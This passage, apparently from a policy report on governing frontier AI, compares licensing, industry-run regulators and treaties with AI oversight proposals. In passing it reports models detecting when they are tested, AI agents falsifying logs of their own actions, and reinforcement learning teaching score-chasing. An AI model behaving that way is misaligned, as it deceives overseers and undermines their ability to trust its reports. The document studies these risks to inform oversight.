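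Hunter's *GMC agrees new structure* (2001) reports that, after Bristol, the GMC agreed to cut its council from 104 members to 35 and give lay members 40 per cent of the seats. From January 2009 the government allowed only 24 members, half doctors and half lay, and replaced elections with independent appointments. Most respondents to a consultation on the new council's composition opposed it, many because they wanted doctors to keep their majority. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2008* (2008) replied that a regulator elected and dominated by doctors would look partial to them. The government's argument was about trust, and it offered no proof that lay members would identify dangerous surgeons sooner.

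The BMA, the doctors' union, complains in *Reform the GMC to protect patients and doctors* (2026) that a draft law would allow the General Medical Council (GMC) to have a board with no doctors. It wants elected doctors to hold a majority again. An AI profession might find it even harder to be impartial. British doctors work in thousands of hospitals and surgeries, but most experts on frontier models work for a few competing companies that share an interest in light regulation.

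### Engineers who sign their plans

American engineers can be personally liable for a design they approve. According to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002), they typically need an accredited degree, an eight-hour exam, four years of experience and a second exam to get a licence. Many people may work on a building's design, but only the person who authorises it for submission to the state needs a licence. The state can fine that engineer or revoke her licence if she works beyond her competence.

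Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers after two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. A late change to the steel rods holding up the walkways had doubled the load on a joint, and nobody had calculated whether the joint could bear it. The change had come from the steel fabricator, but the two engineers were responsible for the design.

Thomas's safety officers would have a similar role. His plan would be easier to administer than licensing everyone who builds AI, because a regulator would need to examine only a few people at each company. It would also work if AI systems took over more of the research, since a human would still have to sign off at the end.

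But nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company from needing a licence, so an engineer who designs a bridge for a city usually needs one and an engineer who designs brakes for a carmaker does not. In 2001 about 40 per cent of American civil engineers had a licence, compared with 10 per cent of electrical engineers. Company employees build almost all frontier AI, so any law on safety officers would have to remove this exemption for them.

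### The software exam

In the late 1990s the Texas engineering board wanted help with a licensing exam for software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American learned society for computing, refused in May 1999 to support licensing. *Not Now, Not Like This* gives its council's reasons. The council thought no test could show that a person would write safe programs, because computing had nothing like a building code to check a design against. It feared that a licence would persuade the public that experts knew how to guarantee safety when they did not. Several council members also suspected that the licensing bodies saw software engineers as a new source of fees.

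A minority of the ACM's advisers wanted it to help with licensing software engineers, because they thought states would probably license them anyway and starting early might help the field mature. Medicine gives this argument some support, since Britain had the General Medical Council before most doctors accepted that germs cause disease. But licensing early can lock in bad methods.

A task force led by Knight and Leveson later examined safety-critical software, such as the programs in medical devices, and unanimously opposed using the existing engineering licence for such software. The licensing exams took about three years to update, and they had to be multiple-choice because candidates who lost marks on other kinds of question had gone to court. Exams like these would not suit AI, where good practice changes within months and safety officers would have to interpret ambiguous results.

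Other organisations, including two IEEE bodies, went ahead and developed an exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). It was first offered in 2013, and NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, decided to drop it after April 2019. Only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. This is weak evidence against a compulsory licence, because most software engineers were exempt from taking the exam, but it does suggest that few people will seek a licence that neither employers nor the law requires.

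### Does reading a code change decisions?

A profession's code might still influence people who have no licence to lose. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants imagined joining a company as its lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

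Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, mostly drawn from questions that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

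The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71 per cent of professionals with the code chose a particular action, compared with 59 per cent of those without it. With groups of this size, the gap would have to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant, and larger still under the stricter threshold needed when running many tests. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, though others found no effect.

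Knowing about a real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would build the software. They may already have been more careful people, but the result suggests future safety officers should learn about actual failures as well as rules. The experiment provides little evidence about licences, because no participant could lose a career for choosing badly.

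### The biologists who paused their own work

Scientists have occasionally restrained themselves without licences. In July 1974 eleven researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Some could have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and others involved viruses that might cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous ones would remain on hold.

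The pause was easy to keep because it lasted only about seven months and covered a short list of experiments that few laboratories could do. Most of the researchers also relied on public grants and would have had trouble publishing forbidden work. From 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, required the scientists it funded to follow safety rules, so their restraint was no longer purely voluntary.

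Commercial competition tested those rules almost at once. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the gene for insulin used a piece of DNA that the institutes had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved DNA. The rules had no effect on the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which was starting to use the same techniques.

AI developers had a similar opportunity in March 2023, when thousands of people, including Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. No leading company stopped. Berg's group had offered to postpone its own experiments, whereas most signatories of the AI letter were asking others to stop. The companies also had investors and rivals to think about, and no public funder could cut off their money.

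### A reason and a right to refuse

Critics of licensing often call it a way for a profession to protect its income. A 2015 White House review found that licences tend to raise prices, and that most studies showed no improvement in quality or safety. Large AI companies might welcome an expensive exam that kept out start-ups and independent researchers. Licensing only the people who sign off the most powerful models would limit this problem, because a company with enough money to train such a model can also afford a safety officer.

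Pressure from employers is harder to deal with. In a 2016 survey at Boeing that a congressional committee later published, 39 per cent of the employees who did approval work for the American aviation regulator reported potential undue pressure. An AI safety officer would face similar pressure from her employer, perhaps with a release date days away and a large part of her pay in company shares. If she resigned, her portable licence would help her less than an accountant's, because she would have few other employers to choose from.

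The ACM's complaint that nobody knows how to certify safe software applies even more strongly to AI, because some models can detect when they are being tested. An honest officer could certify that staff had run the agreed tests and reported every result, but not that the model was safe. That would still be useful, because she could lose her licence for hiding a bad result.

Supporters can reply that employees already face this pressure, and that a licence gives them a reason to resist it. McNamara and colleagues point out that Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating software but took their concerns only to managers. A licensed engineer could have told her manager that she would lose the right to work anywhere in the profession if she signed off on the software. The manager might find this more persuasive than a moral objection, particularly if any engineer who replaced her would face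 the same risk.

Bolsin was a licensed doctor with figures to support him, yet he could not stop the operations at Bristol. A safety officer would therefore need a legal right to refuse as well as a reason to speak. The law could forbid a company to release a model without her signature or to punish her for withholding it. A listed American company that changes its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor over its accounts. An AI company that replaced its safety officer could similarly be required to tell the regulator whether she had refused to sign.

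## Industry-run regulators and the plan for an AI version of FINRA

A safety officer who refuses to approve a model needs a regulator that will support her against her employer. Several AI companies have offered to set up and pay for one. They want to copy FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that polices American stockbrokers under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An AI version would need only one country's consent, so it would be much easier to create than a UN agency.

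### From export controls to an industry plan

In June 2026 the US government began to control new models without a settled system. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* notes that the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's model offline later that month, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions, according to Thomas, who had suggested an SRO for AI in April. The companies had learned that the government could take a product off the market with little warning, even though the system was officially voluntary.

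On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published an essay proposing a standards body like FINRA. The leading developers would fund it, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported praise from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who usually opposes regulation. Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory.

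Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, with the SEC as supervisor. The proposal stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the proposal. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李).

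OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, without government oversight. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. They had not decided whether it should also test models itself, and did not expect its first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers. By early December the companies had not announced a launch.

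Brokers obey FINRA because the law requires them to join and the SEC can step in if FINRA does nothing. The plan copies FINRA's funding but neither of these features, so a company could leave the new authority if it disliked a standard.

### The White House Accord

The government's own answer was the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models, particularly for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board would then check in turn that the monitoring worked and that staff fixed any problems.

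Banks use similar layers, but a bank also has a government supervisor that can fine it. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that the Accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. A hospital that buys an AI system may therefore never learn that the auditor found a fault in it. AI companies also choose their own auditors, who may want to be hired again.

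Zuckerberg had rejected common safety standards, arguing that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Accord mostly follows his principle, although the signatories also agreed to meet and develop standards together. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

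The promises became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor.

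Existing law may also give the Accord some force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The commission can punish companies for deceiving customers, which could include falsely claiming to have an independent auditor. The commission would have a much weaker case against a company that openly abandoned the Accord.

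### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. A month later, the company reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, now had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. The company compared the evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large American banks.

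OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators could see a dangerous behaviour months before an expert panel that depends on published research, but they may not see everything. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that the companies had not given the full access they had promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

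The arrangement is also weaker than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, whereas METR's staff can only report what they find, and no law obliges Anthropic to keep them. The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would change this by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

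### A limit on how capable models may become

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman asked the industry to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, a much more ambitious proposal than an audit. Developers could move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* adds that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A shared limit would reduce some of that disadvantage for a careful company.

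The limit has to be expressed as a number, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one in ten chance, its perplexity is 10. A better model that gives it a one in five chance has a perplexity of 5. Researchers often report the same measure on a different scale, called loss, where lower also means better.

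Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. This can make it much more capable without changing the loss measured earlier. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability.

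| Model | Loss after the first stage | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies would learn to game the measure. They might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach an agent to chase its score instead of doing the task. He preferred a combination of ability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

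A cap on perplexity might still slow progress. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity had improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure it would hold, because companies barred from improving one stage of training would put more effort into the others.

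Competitors that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law. Thomas wants Congress to exempt cooperation on safety, as part of a law that would create a regulator with real powers.

### How a supervised AI regulator would work

Under Thomas's plan, membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a threshold can quickly become a poor guide. Kaplan's disclosures show that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, some much less. One model above the threshold would be enough to make a company a member, but a newcomer might build a strong competitor without crossing it. Thomas expected the measure to be imprecise, so his plan would let the supervisor replace it with a test of ability or name individual companies that were avoiding the rules. He would not let the members set the threshold, because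 established companies could set it to suit themselves.

Thomas would also prefer a different supervisor from the one Bessent proposed. The SEC has long experience with SROs but cannot test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. He would build a new supervising agency around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests frontier models.

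Independent members would outnumber industry members on the regulator's board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Board members would serve for more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas considers this important because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent government agencies at will but could not dismiss a private body's board.

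Suppose AI agents start falsifying the logs of their own actions, as some did in 2026. The supervisor could ask for a rule against this by a fixed date. The regulator's technical staff would draft it and the board would vote on it, but it would take effect only when the supervisor approved it. If the regulator did nothing or proposed an inadequate rule, the supervisor could impose its own. Thomas thinks companies would work quickly because they would rather write the rule themselves.

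Other staff would then audit the companies, including their models used only internally. A company that disputed a finding would first try to negotiate a remedy. If that failed, the dispute would go to a formal hearing, and the company could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The regulator would order lighter penalties such as extra tests, while the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions of models already in use.

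A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the regulator. Thomas puts the annual cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million, so a staff of 200 would cost about $200 million a year. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise that amount. The levy would make the regulator less dependent on any one developer, but the regulator would still depend on the industry, because a few companies own most of the computing power and one of them, Google, also builds frontier models. Congress would therefore need to set the range of the levy in law.

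### FINRA's record

FINRA took its present form in 2007, but Congress first authorised brokers to regulate themselves in 1938. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 people. It writes rules, examines firms, publishes disciplinary records, and can fine, suspend or expel members. Firms generally must join it to sell securities to the public.

Critics accuse FINRA of using these powers too gently. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises on securities lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it based its count on public records.

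The best evidence on misconduct is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), a study by the economists Egan, Matvos and Seru of about 1.2 million American advisers between 2005 and 2015. It found that 7 per cent had a history of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 per cent. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm that employed more offenders than usual.

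These figures suggest that FINRA lets many repeat offenders stay in business. They do not show that a government agency would be stricter, because the study had no comparison group of similar advisers without an industry regulator. The SEC, a government agency, received six substantial complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff over 16 years but never made the simple checks that would have exposed his fraud, the largest of the period. The economists could do their study only because FINRA makes advisers' records public, whereas the White House Accord does not require AI audits to be made public.

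Expulsion, the strongest penalty, would be harder for an AI regulator to use than it is for FINRA. When FINRA expels a small brokerage, thousands of others can serve its customers. Expelling Google or OpenAI would remove a large part of the American industry, and a government that wanted to stay ahead of China would probably intervene. Violations might also be harder to detect, because customers who lose their savings complain, while a skipped safety test may be known only inside the company.

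### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in March 1979 began with a minor fault. A valve then stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but a warning about it had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In December 1979 the American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants.

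About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies examines each plant and rates it on a five-point scale. INPO keeps the ratings secret from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so an executive whose plants rate poorly must face peers who know it. The industry's mutual insurer also charges less for plants with good ratings.

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the companies accept this because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law adds a financial reason, since it can require each operator to pay more than $150 million per reactor towards the damage from an accident at another operator's plant.

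American reactors became more reliable. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and one or fewer by the mid-1990s. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because the government also tightened its rules after the accident.

INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the board of the company that ran the plant, and its two top executives soon left. INPO had known about the bad management first, but the company did not take it seriously until the government used its power to stop the reactor. Both regulators missed a different danger at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that leaking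 acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor.

AI companies have less reason than nuclear companies did to help each other avoid accidents. Most nuclear companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by telling one another how to run a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one may hope to gain business from a rival's accident. Congress could strengthen their shared interest in safety by making them all help pay for the damage any one of them causes, as it did for reactors.

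### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which began in Canada. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. They assessed their own progress, and in the programme's early years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

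King and Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 American plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions figures that companies must report to the government. They compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

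A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), compared members' plants with similar plants belonging to other companies between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Companies may have joined to improve their reputation or discourage new laws, and then had less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

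But the same two economists found in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent. The contrast makes sense, because an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI companies may similarly use shared standards to protect their own secrets and systems, and do less about dangers that mainly threaten other people.

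The American programme began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s, so these results do not describe its present form. They still give reason to be wary of an agreement without penalties. The table compares the three older arrangements with the two that American AI companies were developing in late 2026.

| Arrangement | Can a company stay out? | What happens if it falls short | What the public learns |
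|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Generally not, if it sells securities to the public | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Disciplinary records |
| INPO | In principle, but every American nuclear operator belongs | Dearer insurance and pressure from other chief executives | Not the ratings |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes, by leaving the trade association | Mild pressure from other members | Little about any one company |
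| White House Accord | Yes | No penalty | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Yes, as planned | Undecided | Undecided |

The two AI arrangements look much more like Responsible Care than like FINRA.

### Capture, and what the industry offers in return

An industry that pays for its own regulator has an obvious way to capture it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding with how credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage investments paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed. Giving public members a majority on the board helps, but their interests can shift. For example, a retired official may hope to consult for an AI company after leaving the board.

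The Council on Foreign Relations piece recommends using only money from outside the industry to pay the people who decide what counts as "safe" and "tested", and having AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. This protects impartiality better than Thomas's single levy, though somebody would have to raise the outside money every year.

Capture can also hurt smaller rivals. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will create a barrier for open-source developers, who may have little say in its standards. The head of the Federal Trade Commission has warned companies against using safety to lobby for a protective "moat". Compulsory tests would do rivals little harm, but a standard that banned publishing a model's weights would put some competitors out of business, even if there were good safety reasons for it.

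Supporters reply that a government agency would struggle to do the job. It cannot normally pay an engineer $1 million, and the best experts already work for the companies. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an agency the money and freedom to hire them, but says Congress has never given a direct regulator all of an SRO's advantages. Companies also know where their rivals are likely to cut corners, and may want the regulator to look there.

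The argument from speed is weaker. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed FINRA rule. At the recent pace of progress, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would at least double in that time. But a direct regulator might not be quicker. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

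That bill is one of three in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Two of the three would rely on independent organisations to check the companies, so a public regulator can use private expertise without an SRO. In a second essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Private rules and the American Constitution

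American courts limit how much power Congress can give to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a new coal law that gave a government commission the final say. An industry may therefore help write binding rules if a public agency stays in charge.

Judges still disagree about how much government supervision a private regulator needs. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a private authority for horse racing because the government could not change its rules. Congress gave the government that power within weeks. In 2024 another appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

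The second ruling could make it harder for an industry regulator to respond to an AI emergency. If the regulator discovered that a model was attacking power stations, it might not be able to act on its own to force the developer to shut the model down. The supervisor would need its own emergency powers, and staff on duty at all hours who understood the evidence. Thomas's plan lets the supervisor act directly against companies, partly for constitutional reasons. The authority planned by the three companies would avoid the legal problem because it would exercise no government power, but for the same reason it could bind only the companies that agreed to obey it.

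### Beyond American borders

An American regulator could influence foreign companies that wanted American customers. Thomas would bar cloud companies from offering a foreign model unless the regulator had certified it. Foreign developers would have no vote on the rules, and he thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help write them. For open-weight models, the supervisor would keep a register of approved versions, and any American business using one would have to promise it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

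Such rules would be easier to enforce against businesses than against individuals, who could still download a banned model at home. Kahn suggests that strict American standards might spread abroad, as many countries already rely on American decisions about medicines. But the regulator would have no power over a government that built a model for its own army and never tried to sell it in the United States.

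The regulator's approval might not reassure other countries either. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would probably be reluctant to accept standards from a body that American companies fund. Thomas hopes that countries will eventually test their own companies' models and recognise one another's approvals, which would require them to trust one another's tests.

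Many American opponents of regulation worry more that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this danger is smaller than it seems. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy. On this estimate, the United States could accept some delay without an agreement with China and still stay ahead. But the lead is short, and a regulator that imposed repeated long delays might use it up.

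## What studies of many institutions find, and whom the public trusts

To judge whether international institutions work, some researchers have counted the results of dozens of treaties, or traced what became of hundreds of organisations, including failures that few people remember. They wanted to avoid relying on famous cases, which can be chosen to show success (smallpox, the ozone layer) or failure (North Korea's bomb, the Soviet anthrax leak).

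### 224 studies of treaties

The largest review of treaties is by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects numerically. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as a co-author, Mathieu Poirier, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

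One study might measure child labour and another the volume of trade, so researchers can't simply average their results. Hoffman and his team therefore converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If a study finds that a treaty cut child labour by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, its z-statistic is 2. If another finds that a treaty raised trade by 9 per cent, with a standard error of 3, its z-statistic is 3. They could then combine the results for each type of treaty and look for features that went with higher z-statistics.

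The scores are a better guide to whether treaties had an effect than to how large it was. A very large study that found a fall in child labour of only 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.05, would score 4, twice as much as the study that found a fall of 4 points.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, child labour rose in countries that had joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Despite the title of *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman say only that many treaties outside trade and finance have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough.

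The team also compared four ways of holding governments to their promises: sharing information, monitoring, hearing complaints and imposing penalties. Outside trade and finance, only penalties were associated with better results. The researchers had said they would compare treaties by subject and by enforcement in a published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so they probably did not choose these comparisons because the results looked striking.

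The evidence on penalties is thin, so it is only a weak argument against an AI agency that could inspect but not punish. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, along with two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the finding therefore depends on two environmental treaties. An AI agreement would probably have most in common with a security treaty, but none of the security treaties had penalties, so the study cannot show what effect they would have there.

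Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Treaties among smaller groups of countries also tended to do better, perhaps because those countries already agreed on more or had to make fewer compromises. This gives some support to starting an AI agreement with a small coalition. But treaties negotiated through economic bodies are mostly about trade and finance, so it is hard to tell whether the forum or the subject made the difference.

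### Keeping promises that change nothing

An older dispute concerns what it means when governments keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, argued that it is reasonable to assume governments usually mean to comply. They treated this as a working assumption because they thought nobody could measure compliance with treaties in general. In their view, many breaches happen because the wording is unclear, a government lacks money or skilled officials, or change takes time. On this view, the natural remedy is to help the government, as members of the Montreal Protocol did when Russia missed its deadline, and to hold penalties in reserve.

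George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They largely accepted that compliance was high and that governments had achieved it with little enforcement. But they thought this was often because treaties required little more than governments would have done anyway. In those cases, high compliance is weak evidence that governments would keep more demanding promises without penalties.

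Suppose ten countries have AI developers. Six already require a month of safety testing before a company releases a model, and four require none. The countries could negotiate either of two treaties.

| | One month of testing, no penalties | Three months of testing, with trade penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The six countries that already require a month | All ten |
| Members that comply | 6 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
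| Countries that change their rules | None | 7 |

Under the first treaty, every member requires testing and no outsider does. A researcher who compared the two groups might credit the treaty with the difference, although the treaty changed nothing. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the countries that join already differ from those that stay out. The second treaty has a worse compliance rate but makes seven countries test for longer.

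Downs's later paper, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared how much a set of environmental agreements required governments to change with how strong their enforcement was. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Governments seem to add penalties when they ask more of each other, though a correlation cannot show whether the penalties made them comply.

A treaty can also look harmful because of which governments choose to sign it. One study in Hoffman's review found that governments were less likely to torture a year after signing the Convention against Torture, while another found that signing made torture more likely. The researchers suggested that authoritarian governments may sign such treaties for quick political advantage. If those governments were already becoming more brutal, the treaty would appear to have caused torture that would have happened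 anyway.

The same problem affects another of the review's findings. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, studies found the largest effects when they measured from the date a treaty was signed, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date it came into force. Hoffman, who wrote the article, thinks negotiations change governments' behaviour by persuading them and setting expectations. But governments may also sign when they have already begun to change for other reasons.

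Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing members with outsiders that looked similar before the members joined. In 2005 political scientists disagreed about an International Monetary Fund rule that limits restrictions on payments for imports. Jana von Stein argued that much of the rule's apparent effect came from which countries accepted it. According to PoliSciData's *New View on Treaty Effects*, Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins compared similar countries and found that treaties could both attract governments inclined to comply and constrain them afterwards. Such a comparison would be almost impossible for frontier AI, because no other country is much like the United States or China.

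### Organisations that die and organisations that only meet

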